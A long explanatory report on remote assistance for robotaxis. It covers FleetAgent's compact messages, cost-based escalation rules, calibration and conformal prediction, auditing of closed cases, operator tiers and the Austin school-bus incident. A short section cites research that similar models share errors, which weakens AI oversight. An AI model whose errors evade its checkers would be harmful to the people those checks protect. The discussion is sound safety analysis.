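Each car sends a compact message instead of video. It contains map elements, such as lane dividers, road edges and crosswalks, each represented as a chain of points. It also gives the position, heading and predicted path of every nearby moving object, and the car's own plan as a series of points. The car already computes all this to drive, so the message requires no extra onboard computation.

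A compact message takes up 40.5 kilobytes, while the raw images from the car's cameras take up about 25 megabytes, or 625 times as much. This comparison overstates the saving, because the larger figure is exactly the size of six uncompressed images of 1,600 by 900 pixels, and a real centre would receive compressed video, which is far smaller. In laboratory tests on a public 5G network, the delay was 80 to 200 milliseconds for a compact message and 800 to 1,000 for the raw images, but this difference is also partly a result of using uncompressed images.

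#### The model

A language model could read the same data as text, but writing out all the coordinates often takes more than 10,000 tokens, the word fragments that such models process. FleetAgent has a component called VecFormer that turns each line or path into a single embedding, a list of numbers that the model can take in place of a token. VecFormer then keeps a fixed number, K, of the map elements and objects that matter most for the car's plan. It computes the relevance of each one as

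α_i = (W_Q F_ego)ᵀ (W_K F_ctx,i) / √d_head

Here F_ego is the embedding of the robotaxi's plan and F_ctx,i is the embedding of the i-th map element or object. The learned matrices W_Q and W_K convert the two embeddings so they can be compared. Their product is large when they match well, and dividing it by the square root of d_head, the number of values in each converted embedding, keeps it within a workable range. For example, if the robotaxi plans to turn left across traffic, an oncoming car should get a high value and a car parked behind the robotaxi a low one.

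The selected embeddings go into Qwen2.5-VL, an openly available vision-language model, along with a text prompt. Selection reduces the number of context tokens by 43.7% and makes the model 14.8% faster, with hardly any effect on its accuracy. Selecting a fixed number of embeddings, K, could still leave out an important pedestrian in a crowded scene, so Peng and colleagues suggest varying K with the scene.

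The model mainly saves temporary memory, using 1,241 megabytes per message instead of the text version's 20,522, which matters when a server has to assess many cars at once. Handling one message at a time on a single Nvidia A100 chip, FleetAgent responds in 4.4 seconds on average. At that speed, one chip could assess about 800 messages an hour, so checking 4,000 cars once a minute would take about 300 chips. Processing messages in batches should reduce that number considerably.

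A warning that takes 4.4 seconds may come too late for a car about to hit something, but it would come soon enough for one that has stopped and is waiting for an operator. The summary could be ready before the operator opens the request.

#### The training data

Training such a model requires examples of cars doing the wrong thing, and large collections of real failures are hard to obtain. Peng and colleagues therefore made their own examples from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded human driving. They used the human driver's path as one plan for each scene. They also sorted the recorded paths into 15 types, such as going straight while accelerating or turning while slowing down, and produced worse plans for some scenes by replacing the driver's path with one of a different type. For example, a car that had been keeping a steady distance from the vehicle in front might now accelerate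 into it.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model drafted the descriptions and urgency scores, and human annotators corrected them. A score of 0 meant the plan was safe and efficient, 5 meant it was safe but inefficient, and 10 meant immediate danger.

The resulting dataset, VecEval, has 12,754 training examples and 1,982 test examples. A substituted plan replaces the human driver's own path in 1,244 of the training examples and 289 of the test examples, or about one test example in seven.

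These substitutions resemble sudden blunders more than the situations in which robotaxis ask for help. A car facing contradictory lane markings usually stops rather than accelerating into the vehicle in front. Its plan to stay put is safe but inefficient, which is a 5 on the annotators' scale. The plan of a car that stops in front of a fire station is also a 5. An operator would want to know the difference between these cases, but the scale does not require the model to distinguish them.

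#### The results

The main measure is the intervention failure rate. The model's score counts as a failure if it is below the human score or more than 2 points above it. If the annotators gave a plan 5, the model passes with 5, 6 or 7 and fails with 4 or 8. The rule is stricter about low scores because overlooking a dangerous car is usually worse than checking a safe one. To evaluate the text, Peng and colleagues used Lingo-Judge, which automatically compares explanations of driving scenes with reference answers.

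| Model | Input | Intervention failure rate | Explanations the judge accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| FleetAgent | Compact messages | 12.12% | 55.93% |
| GPT-4o | Text version of the messages | 13.63% | 26.03% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Bird's-eye images | 13.83% | 22.25% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Text version of the messages | 15.14% | 52.22% |
| GPT-4o | Camera images | 15.24% | 18.26% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Camera images | 15.90% | 55.63% |
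| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Text version of the messages | 16.00% | 78.61% |
| GPT-4o | Bird's-eye images | 16.05% | 15.49% |

FleetAgent had the lowest failure rate, with about 240 failures among the 1,982 examples. GPT-4o with text had about 270, and Qwen2.5-VL with text had about 300. Peng and colleagues emphasise that FleetAgent's rate was 19.9% lower than that of Qwen2.5-VL with text. They trained FleetAgent on examples of this kind, while the general-purpose models had no such training, and they point out that the comparison is not controlled. The other models were also old by June 2026, when the paper appeared, and a newer one might do better without special training.

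The failure rates are also close to what a program could achieve by always answering 2, without looking at the scene. Its answer can never be more than 2 points too high, so it fails only when the human score is above 2. If the annotators gave all the human drivers' own plans a 2 or less, this program would fail on at most the 289 substituted plans, or 14.6% of the test. That would beat five of the seven results for other models and come within 2.5 percentage points of FleetAgent. The program would do worse if the annotators scored some human driving above 2, as they may well have done if they judged it inefficient. The single failure rate for all examples does not show how many of the dangerous plans received a low score. A centre would need to know this because its operators would overlook those cars.

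The measure also doesn't reflect the size of an error. If the annotators gave a plan 10, a rating of 9 counts as a failure just as a rating of 0 does, although the 9 would hardly change the car's place in the queue.

The judge accepted 56% of FleetAgent's explanations and 79% of Gemini's. But Gemini had drafted the reference texts before people corrected them, so Peng and colleagues include it only for reference. Even so, Gemini had one of the highest failure rates on urgency. In one example, a car slows down to give way to an oncoming vehicle. FleetAgent gave this a low urgency score, while Gemini treated the safe stop as a danger. Good descriptions do not guarantee good urgency scores, so a company that wants software for both jobs should test them separately.

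Peng and colleagues also tested FleetAgent on Nu-X, an existing dataset of driving explanations. It beat earlier systems on two measures of how closely the wording matches a reference text, but scored lower than ALN-P3 on a third (26.72 against 35.2). An operator doesn't need any particular wording, so these scores have little bearing on whether the summaries would be useful.

All the tests used recorded data and involved no operators, so it is still unknown whether the summaries help people understand a scene faster. Operators who trust a wrong summary may choose the wrong reply, but if they check every summary against the video, they may save no time. Peng and colleagues plan to study operators next.

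#### What the messages leave out

FleetAgent's messages contain only what the car has recognised. If a car mistakes wet concrete for ordinary road, the message will describe an ordinary lane and a sensible plan to drive along it, and FleetAgent would have no basis for giving that plan a high score. It can check the car's plan but can hardly check the car's perception. The test could not reveal this weakness because Peng and colleagues altered the plans but left the scene descriptions correct.

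SoftBank and KDDI send camera footage, from which the model might detect the concrete. Footage requires more data, and the model may misread it too. A centre could combine the two methods by assessing compact messages from all its cars and requesting video from those that score highly or ask for help. This would limit the data sent, but the centre would still miss a car that had misread the road and scored low.

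The Japanese company NTT has a model that estimates whether a remote-monitoring video stream is good enough for detecting objects and alerts operators if it is not. The International Telecommunication Union adopted the method as a standard, Recommendation P.1199 (Telematics Wire, 2025). NTT designed it for human operators, but a vision-language model would need a similar check because it may describe a blurred scene as confidently as a sharp one.

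### A better car or an extra tier

If a company announces that its staff now handle fewer requests per mile, either the cars or the remote software may have improved. Suppose a fleet used to send 100 requests an hour and its operators now handle 60. The ADS may have improved so that the cars send only 60, or the cars may still send 100 and an automated first tier may resolve 40 of them.

The two cases would differ if the company switched off the remote software. If the cars had improved, the number of requests reaching people would stay the same. If a first tier had been settling requests, people would immediately receive 40 more an hour. A company that relies on a first tier therefore needs a plan for losing it, which it would not need if the cars themselves had improved.

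By this test, most of the progress that US companies describe is in the car itself. Waymo attributes the fall in its requests per mile to a better automated driving system. Motional's training on reviewed paths also improves the car, but it adds no software that handles requests before a person sees them.

The same model might also run either in the car or on the edge server. SoftBank argues that doing the heavy computation on the edge server spares the car from carrying a large computer. This advantage will shrink as the computers in cars become more powerful. Remote software that sees the same images as the ADS and has learned from similar data may also repeat the ADS's mistakes, and asking it would then add little.

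A first tier has a more lasting advantage if it has information that the car lacks. When a person answers one car's request for help at roadworks, software at the centre could pass the answer to the next car, after checking that the cones have not moved. Even with better driving software, the second car would not have that information on its own. SoftBank's and KDDI's models and FleetAgent mainly interpret data from the car concerned, so their trials and tests offer little evidence about sharing answers between cars.

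### Use in live service

No robotaxi operator is known to use software that answers requests in live service before a person sees them. Senator Edward J. Markey's office reviewed letters from seven US companies and found that all of them rely on human workers. The office described no software that handles requests before they reach those workers. Aurora told the senator that its specialists provide "additional human context" when a truck sends a trigger.

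The letters are weaker evidence than they may seem, because the senator asked 14 questions and none was about such software. In one, the senator asked how long it takes until "a human begins interaction", which assumes that a human always does. Aurora also withheld operational details as commercially sensitive, and May Mobility mentioned "proprietary" remote assistance software without saying what it does. TechDaily's *Robotaxi Companies Refuse to Reveal Remote Assistance Usage* reports that Waymo and May Mobility called their request rates confidential, while Tesla left the question out of its reply.

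A company could therefore be using software to rank or summarise requests without having mentioned it. It is less likely that any of the seven had software answering a large share of requests in early 2026, because the companies described people as the source of the advice, and omitting a program that gave much of it would have been seriously misleading. They also had good reason to mention such a program, since the senator had complained that the cars depend too much on people. However, the letters date from February and March and provide no evidence about Chinese operators such as Apollo Go, Pony AI and WeRide.

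Simple sorting is already routine. Waymo, for example, matches requests to certified agents. Assigning requests by type and agent availability falls far short of judging how dangerous a scene is, but a company could readily add an urgency score at this step.

Most of the announced plans keep people involved. KDDI's supervisor will make the final decision when the agent goes into use. In South Korea, Kakao Mobility plans to open a 24-hour control centre where vision-language models detect anomalies and support remote intervention and emergency response, according to Blockport's *Kakao Mobility Reveals Level 4 Autonomous Roadmap*. Only SoftBank aims to remove the operator altogether, and it has set no public date.

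## When the software should pass a case to a person

A program that answers requests from robotaxis, like the traffic model SoftBank is testing, must either settle each case itself or escalate it to a person. Escalating every case saves no labour, but if the program never escalates, only the car's own checks can catch the program's mistakes before the car acts on them.

### The escalation rule

Let p be the chance that the software's answer is wrong, and q the chance that a person's answer is wrong. L is the cost of a wrong answer. Escalating costs w, which covers the operator's time and the extra waiting. If the software answers, the expected cost is p × L. If a person answers, it is q × L + w. The software should therefore escalate when

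(p − q) × L > w

which is the same as saying that p is greater than q + w/L.

In a hypothetical example, people get one answer in 1,000 wrong, so q = 0.001, and each escalation costs $2. If the question is whether a car should keep waiting behind a delivery van, a wrong answer wastes about $50 of people's time. The threshold is 0.001 + 2/50 = 0.041, so the software can answer if its chance of error is below about 4%. If the question is whether a car may cross a junction where the traffic signal is dark, most mistakes would do no harm, but a few would cause a collision, and the average cost of a mistake is $10,000. The threshold falls to 0.001 + 2/10,000 = 0.0012, so the software has to be almost as reliable as a person.

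Using one confidence threshold for all requests is therefore a mistake. If the software used the van's threshold at the junction, it could answer with a 4% chance of error, at an expected cost of $400, when asking a person would cost $12. If it used the junction's threshold for the van, it would escalate a case with a 1% chance of error, spending $2 to avoid an expected loss of 45 cents.

The cost of waiting is part of w, so the thresholds also depend on how busy the centre is. If a queue raised w from $2 to $10, the van's threshold would rise from 0.041 to 0.201, but the junction's would rise only from 0.0012 to 0.002. A busy centre can therefore leave many more low-cost cases like the van to the software, but hardly any more dangerous ones like the junction.

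*Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* traces the version of this idea based on expected loss to Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Chow's pattern-recognition program declines to answer when the expected loss from answering exceeds a fixed penalty for declining. The rule above also accounts for the possibility that the person who takes over is wrong.

Someone still has to assign a cost to mistakes. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), which applies a similar rule to content moderation, calculates the cost of escalation as review time multiplied by the reviewers' hourly pay, and estimates the cost of an error as the revenue lost when customers leave. Lost revenue would be a poor measure for a robotaxi company, because a wrong answer may injure a pedestrian who isn't a customer.

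Some wrong answers can also do more harm than others. The Waymo car that passed a stopped school bus in Austin after a remote agent's wrong answer had at first stopped correctly, before any other vehicle did. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and an agent in Michigan replied "No". The car then passed the bus without crashing, but a mistaken "yes" would have caused only a short delay. It would make sense to let software tell a car to stay stopped on fairly weak evidence, and to require much stronger evidence before it tells the car to go.

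### Knowing when a person would do better

The rule needs an estimate of q as well as p. In "learning to defer", engineers train a separate model, the rejector, to decide whether the software or a person should answer. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes the best possible rejector for the simplest case, in which all errors are equally serious and using a person's time carries no penalty. This rejector defers whenever the person is more likely than the software to be right, which is the escalation rule with w = 0.

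Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the rejector must be accurate enough to find the cases where the person is better. This is impossible in general if the person has information that the rejector lacks. Suppose operators can see the city's roadworks notices but the software has no access to them, and half of the cases have a notice. Operators are wrong in 0.1% of cases with a notice and 3% of cases without one, while the software is wrong in 1% of both. Operators' average error rate is 1.55%, so the rejector never defers to them. With access to the notices, it could send the cases that have one to a person and reduce the overall error rate from 1% to 0.55%. A company in this position should connect the notices to the software before it tries to improve the rejector.

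At the other extreme, a rejector that could predict exactly when a skilled person would be right might reproduce so much of that person's judgement that the person was no longer needed.

An operator's reliability also changes during a shift. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou and Wynn (2026) train a rejector on an expert's recent record of right and wrong answers, so that it can adjust to changes caused by fatigue or bias. Their method outperformed earlier ones on image classification, medical diagnosis and hate speech detection. If fatigue raised q from 0.001 to 0.005, the threshold at the dark junction would rise from 0.0012 to 0.0052, and the software should keep some cases it would otherwise have escalated. This adjustment is difficult for a remote centre because nobody may discover a wrong answer until days later, after the tired operator has rested.

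### Why p is hard to know

Software can produce a confidence figure for each answer, but the figure may be wrong. A program is well calibrated if, among all the answers it gives a 1% chance of error, about 1% are wrong. The harm from poor calibration depends on the stakes. If the software understates p by one percentage point, it keeps some cases it should pass to a person, and loses at most 50 cents on each van case and $100 on each junction case.

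*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested how eight language models decide whether to pass a case to a person, using records of human decisions on matters such as loans and hotel bookings. It compared the accuracy implied by each model's behaviour with its real accuracy, and found overconfidence in 201 of 304 combinations of model and test condition. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an implied accuracy of 80% against a real one of 78%. But it underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 percentage points on loan approvals and overestimated it by up to 27 on toxic comments. A remote centre that checked only the average would miss errors like these.

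The models also differed in how much risk they accepted before escalating. When given the likely accuracy of a prediction, GPT-5-mini escalated half the time if that accuracy was 53%, while GPT-5-nano, from the same developer, did so at 91%. Newer models have long overtaken these two small ones, but the result is a good reason to measure any model's escalation behavior before relying on it.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then trained one model to work through the costs explicitly, after which it made almost perfect decisions. However, the prompt supplied the accuracy figure, and when they removed it, the share of correct decisions fell to about 84% because the model made up a figure. Training had taught it the arithmetic, which a line of ordinary code can do, but not how to estimate p. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives the same escalation threshold for a small model that can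 hand over to a larger one. Shaikh proves that the extra cost of bad decisions depends on how well the small model's estimate is calibrated, and concludes that engineers gain more from improving the estimate than from refining the decision rule.

Uncertainty estimates are still poor for models that interpret driving scenes. In *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) tested five models on several sets of driving questions. The models correctly answered between 46% and 56% of the questions from French driving theory tests. The researchers also measured how well an uncertainty score separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The models scored between 49 and 57. DriveFusionQA, a model built for driving, had the lowest calibration error of the five but scored 49.

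That combination is possible because calibration concerns averages. A program that is right half the time and always reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help in choosing which cases to escalate. An automated first tier needs confidence that is calibrated and also tends to be higher when its answer is right. Mammen and colleagues tested only models small enough to run quickly in a car. A remote centre could use a larger one, so the scores probably understate the performance available to it. But they are so close to chance that a company should test a larger model before assuming it solves the problem.

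#### Unfamiliar scenes

A model's confidence is least reliable in unfamiliar scenes, which make up much of a remote centre's work. A model calibrated on ordinary driving would therefore handle a different mix of cases there. That mix also changes as the cars improve, as it has at Motional.

Fog is a simple example of how a model can lose the information it needs. Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, added artificial fog to 1,000 photographs and asked five small vision-language models to identify an object from four choices. At a visibility of about two metres, the four models that had been confident on clear pictures were right about 25% of the time, as they would be if they guessed. Their average confidence, calculated from the probabilities they assigned to the answers, was still between 68% and 84%. With a threshold of 4%, the software would escalate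 even at 84% confidence, so a strict centre would catch many of these cases. But when the models had to state their confidence as a number, the averages were as high as 100%, and software relying on a stated confidence of 100% would escalate nothing.

The models did much better when Fauzan and Surya offered them the choice "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide", which they chose more often as their accuracy fell. A plain "I don't know" worked less well for one model. A company could easily try this, but artificial fog is easier to recognise than an unusual arrangement of cones, which a model can misread even when the picture is clear.

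Misreading of that kind may be the larger problem. *VL-Calibration* (2026) reports a manual review of 1,000 answers from vision-language models, in which most of the confident mistakes came from seeing objects or features that were not there. The paper also introduces training meant to improve the model's confidence estimates for what it sees. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tested that training by altering parts of the model's written reasoning and checking whether its stated confidence changed. The model's confidence in what it saw changed little in about 64 to 73% of cases before the training and 70 to 79% after it. The stated confidence was mostly unconnected to the written reasoning, so a sensible explanation gives an operator little reason to trust the number.

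A rejector has the same weakness if its training did not include such scenes. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) tested learned deferral on blurred and noisy images. With one method, lowering the penalty for deferring sometimes made the system defer less, when it should have deferred more.

### Robots that ask for help

Engineers can set the threshold using the model's confidence scores on past cases, rather than taking its confidence at face value. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) did this in *Robots That Ask For Help* for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. If a robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one, it should ask which bowl is meant.

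The KnowNo method uses a statistical technique called conformal prediction. A language model lists possible next steps and gives each a score. Beforehand, the researchers collect calibration cases, typically 400, for which they know the correct step. For each case, they subtract the score the model gave the correct step from one, then sort the results from smallest to largest. For a target success rate of 85%, the basic method takes the 341st of the 400 values (401 × 0.85, rounded up). If that value is 0.8, the robot keeps every option that scores at least 0.2. It acts if only one option is left and asks a person if there are more.

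In the blocked-lane example, the software might give 0.55 to following the temporary lines, 0.30 to waiting and 0.15 to turning back. Two options reach 0.2, so it passes the case to a person. If following the lines had scored 0.9, the software would have answered without involving a person.

This method is attractive because its success rate does not depend on the model's confidence being accurate. When Ren and colleagues substituted GPT-3.5, whose scores were skewed towards certain answer letters, the robot still met its target but needed help in 86% of cases instead of 67%. In a test with a real robot arm sorting toy food, KnowNo completed 74% of tasks against a target of 75% and asked for help at 58% of steps, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

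Robotaxis would need far more calibration data. With a permitted error rate of 1 in 10,000, conformal prediction needs at least 9,999 calibration cases before it can exclude any option. With 400, it would have to keep every option and ask a person every time. The guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the calibration cases and people always answer correctly. It covers the average over all cases, so failures could be concentrated at railway crossings while the overall rate stayed within the limit. The method controls how often the robot fails, regardless of how serious the failures are, so a company would need a separate target for each class of request.

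*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) found that overconfident models make robots ask for help too often. A model that is sure of a wrong answer gives the right one a very low score. Conformal prediction then has to set a low cut-off to include the right answer, and many useless options pass too. The paper's method reduced unnecessary requests by having the model first list what the person might want and how likely each possibility was.

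*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) bases the threshold on whether the robot completes the whole task, since one doubtful step can spoil later ones. A remote centre could similarly judge an answer by whether the car got safely back into traffic. For example, "Pass on the left" may be correct but still leave the car stuck behind a second obstacle ten metres on.

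### When the software and the car make the same mistake

The car checks advice before following it, which should make the first tier's errors less dangerous. If 1% of the software's answers are wrong and the car independently catches 90% of those, only 0.1% of all answers are wrong and get through. But if the car and the software misread the scene in the same way, the check will miss the error, and up to 1% get through. If half of the errors were shared and the car caught 90% of the rest, 0.55% would get through.

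Shared errors also change the escalation rule. At the dark junction, if the car caught 90% of both the software's and the operators' mistakes, the threshold would rise from 0.0012 to 0.003, ignoring the consequences of the mistakes it caught. If it caught 90% of the operators' mistakes but none of the software's, the threshold would fall to 0.0003. A company that assumes its checks are independent could set the threshold ten times too high.

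Research on language models gives some reason to expect shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable. Neither paper studied a car and a remote centre, but replacing the first tier's model with a better one could reduce its errors while making the remaining ones harder for the car to catch.

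The risk is greatest if both programs have the same origin. Waymo says in *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) that it builds its AI around a single model. The company has not announced a first tier, but one based on that model might miss the same things the car misses. A separate vision-language model would have its own weaknesses. Waymo (2026) finds that such models reason well about unusual scenes but don't have enough spatial awareness on their own, so it combines them with faster software and data from several kinds of sensor.

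How much the two programs' errors overlap also depends on the question. The car's laser sensors can detect a wall whatever the camera images show, but both programs probably rely on the cameras to tell whether a light is red, and glare on the lens can mislead both. A company can measure the overlap for each type of request by replaying known wrong answers to the car's software and counting how many it refuses.

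### Auditing closed cases

When the software closes a case, no person has seen it, and a mistake that causes no crash or complaint may go unnoticed. The company therefore needs people to review a random sample of these cases. If the true error rate is r, the chance of finding no errors in n cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when n is about 3/r, so reviewers need about 3/r cases without an error to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below r. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, that is about 30,000 cases.

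The sample has to be larger if reviewers find any errors:

| Error rate to rule out | Cases needed with no errors | With one error | With two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

The delivery-van class is easy to audit because 72 error-free cases are enough to show an error rate below 4.1%. The dark-junction class needs about 2,500 error-free cases to show a rate below 0.12%.

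Good software can fail such an audit by bad luck. If its true error rate is 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 cases without an error. The company should plan for a larger sample from the start. It should not keep adding cases until the result looks good, because that makes the stated confidence too high.

Reviewing 30,000 cases at two minutes each would take 1,000 hours. Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly marked one correct answer in 1,000 as an error, they would report about 30 errors in a sample that had none, so a second reviewer has to check each reported error. If they missed a fifth of the real errors, the company would need 37,500 clean cases instead of 30,000. Reviewers should judge the scene before seeing the software's answer, and they should have the video of what happened next, which the software did not have.

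Many closed cases may come from the same place. *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats questions about one driving scene as statistically dependent and calculates margins of error by resampling whole scenes. If ten cars send a case about each set of roadworks and the software gives all ten the same answer, 30,000 cases cover only 3,000 different scenes. The audit would still describe the past month correctly, but it would support a forecast of about 1 in 1,000 for new roadworks.

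Before the software answers any real requests, a company can have it produce answers in the background while people continue to decide, and reviewers can compare the two. Reviewers should not assume that the human answer is correct. In the Austin case, reviewers who did so would have marked software wrong for recognising the school bus.

### Requests that should always go to a person

Taken literally, the escalation rule does not reserve any class of request for people. However high L is, the software should answer if it is less likely than a person to be wrong. But it can take years to show this. If a fleet gets ten requests a day about stopped school buses, collecting 30,000 takes more than eight years, and a major change to the software restarts the count. Until there is enough evidence, requests about stopped school buses, railway crossings, instructions from police, and collisions should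 go to a person, whatever confidence the software reports.

Companies already reserve some cases for particular staff. Waymo has a US-based team for accidents and contact with the police, according to The News' *Waymo and Tesla cars rely on remote human operators, not just AI*. In healthcare, *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (2025) describes a system of AI agents that can send a case to a person because of its risk alone. Most of the cases it sent to a person when the agents were more than 90% confident were ones it had rated as high or critical risk.

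Reserving such cases for people lowers the closure rate, so managers may be tempted to stop doing it. Koopman warns that counting a robotaxi's requests for help harms safety if it puts pressure on the company to reduce them. A closure-rate target would create the same pressure at the first tier, because the easiest way to meet it is to permit a higher chance of error.

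## How human operators are organised and where they err

People will still handle some requests, however much the software takes over, and robotaxi companies already divide this work into tiers. Waymo divides it mainly by operators' training, and Tesla by how much control an operator is allowed to use.

### The tiers at three companies

Most of Waymo's requests go to a shared pool of agents. Agents must pass a test for each type of request before they handle it live, and their accounts give them access only to the tools they are certified to use. No agent is assigned to particular cars, so an agent's next request may come from another city.

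The Event Response Team, made up of Waymo's most senior assistants, handles more serious cases. All of its members work in the United States. According to Waymo's letter to Senator Markey, they respond to collisions, deal with police and passengers, collect data for regulators and arrange towing. Much of this work doesn't involve advising the car. For example, after a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026, an agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026).

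At Tesla, one operator can work up through several levels of control. The operator may first advise the car, change its destination or route points, reboot a system, or nudge the car a short way forward or back. The operator takes direct control only when all of these have failed. Tesla's letter says an operator can take over only when the car is moving at 2 miles per hour or less. If the automated driving system then grants access, the operator can drive at up to 10 miles per hour. The software checks the connection and the car's systems before it accepts any commands. Tesla allows direct control so that an operator can move a badly placed car without waiting for an employee or the emergency services to reach it.

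Motional's agents can escalate to supervisors in the same centre. The supervisor can look at the agent's screen, so the agent should need less time to explain the scene.

| Company | First person to respond | Next tier | If remote help fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | An agent certified for that type of request | The Event Response Team | The team arranges towing |
| Tesla | An operator who advises or nudges the car | The operator takes direct control | An employee or first responder moves the car |
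| Motional | An agent who approves or suggests a path | A supervisor on site | Field staff go to the car |

Help from the company can be slow. During a mass shooting in Austin in early 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance, and a police officer got in and drove the car out of the way, Axios reported. In an emergency like this, the person nearest the car may be the most useful, even if that person doesn't work for the company.

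### The roles researchers propose

In the control-centre framework by Wolf and colleagues, one person watches the whole fleet and another helps a single car. Waymo's agents do only the second job, since they don't watch cars between requests. Its Event Response Team handles some of the first person's duties, such as dealing with emergencies. Waymo therefore divides work by how serious the case is, while Wolf and colleagues divide it by how many cars a person has to keep track of.

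Koopman, in *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*, proposes six roles, each with its own part in safety: operator (meaning driver), supervisor, decider, responder, standby and maintainer. Tesla's staff would be operators while they steer a car. A Waymo agent who tells a car whether a traffic light is red seems closest to a decider, and a member of the Event Response Team seems closest to a responder.

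These roles are more useful than job titles because one person can move between them within a minute. A Tesla operator who approves a route and then steers the car needs different skills for each task and can cause different kinds of harm. Koopman strongly disagrees with the idea, which he traces to the AVSC guidance, that remote assistants play no part in safety. In *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, Koopman (2026) suggests that if a human driver would be accountable for a mistake, the assistant and the employer should be too, but only as far as they could have avoided contributing to the harm. Under this test, an assistant who misread a clear picture would bear some of the blame, but more would fall on the company if it had supplied a picture too poor to read.

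### The school bus in Austin

The best-documented mistake by a remote assistant happened in Austin on 12 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes it in a preliminary report that draws on video of the scene.

At about 7:55 on a clear, dry morning, a school bus travelling west stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing, and it had extended both stop arms, the signs that fold out from the driver's side. The road has two through-lanes in each direction and no central divider. An empty Waymo car approaching from the other direction was the first vehicle to stop.

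Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus in the lane to the right of the Waymo before an agent in Novi replied "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same. In all, the Waymo and five ordinary passenger cars passed the bus, and there was no crash.

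The NTSB has not yet determined why this happened. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. Neither explanation looks likely. Waymo's agents with foreign licences work in the Philippines, and its American centres have the shorter network delay. The bus was also loading throughout the exchange, so a picture a fraction of a second old would still have shown its stop arms out.

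The wording of the question may have contributed, because it combines whether the vehicle is a school bus with whether its signals are active, and "No" could be an answer to either. Flashing lights are also dark part of the time, so an agent who glanced between flashes might think they were off. The cars driving past could have strengthened that impression. These explanations are conjecture, but a company could guard against such mistakes with little effort by asking about the lights and the stop arms separately, and by offering "I can't tell" as an answer that keeps the car stopped.

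#### The companies' assurance

The senator's office cites this case against the companies' assurance that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but the case doesn't contradict Waymo's letter. Waymo said its ADS is designed to refuse unsafe paths, whereas the agent in Austin supplied a fact, which the car could hardly check. Zoox's promise to ignore guidance that conflicts with reality is much harder to keep, because a car can detect the conflict only if it already has the right answer.

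#### What investigators have found since

Waymo's cars can also pass a stopped school bus without any mistake by an agent. In December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US car-safety regulator, describes the fault, which let cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus set off again before its lights went off or its stop arm folded in. To a bystander, this would look exactly like the January incident, and only the record of the exchange with the agent distinguishes the two.

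Waymo had installed the update by 17 November, according to *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026), so the January mistake came after the update. An update that makes a car wait properly for a bus won't prevent this kind of mistake unless it also changes how the car responds when an agent answers "No".

Late in 2025, the Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when pupils were travelling to and from school, but Waymo refused. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that another Waymo car passed a bus on a special-needs route on 14 January, and that the NTSB added a case from 25 March to its investigation.

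On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether a recall had solved the problem of school bus safety violations. Most of the violations occurred after Waymo said it had finished the recall update (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). NHTSA will also investigate the causes of these later violations. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). The lack of citations is encouraging, but those months include the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it.

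Austin's school district documented 19 violations, and schools in Atlanta documented another six. The NTSB's account links the 12 January incident to an agent's answer, but nobody has published a similar account of the others, so agents may have contributed to several of them or to none. The remedy depends on whether they did, because better driving software would fix the software's mistakes, but agents' mistakes would require better questions or training.

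Waymo withdraws an agent's certificate immediately after a mistake and requires retraining. This may stop that agent from repeating the error, but if the question the agent was asked is confusing, the next agent will get it too. Aurora investigates its tools and procedures as well as the person who made the mistake. May Mobility turns a badly handled session into a simulation for further training and counsels the agent individually. Other agents can also learn from the mistake if the company can include it in their training.

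### Crashes under remote control

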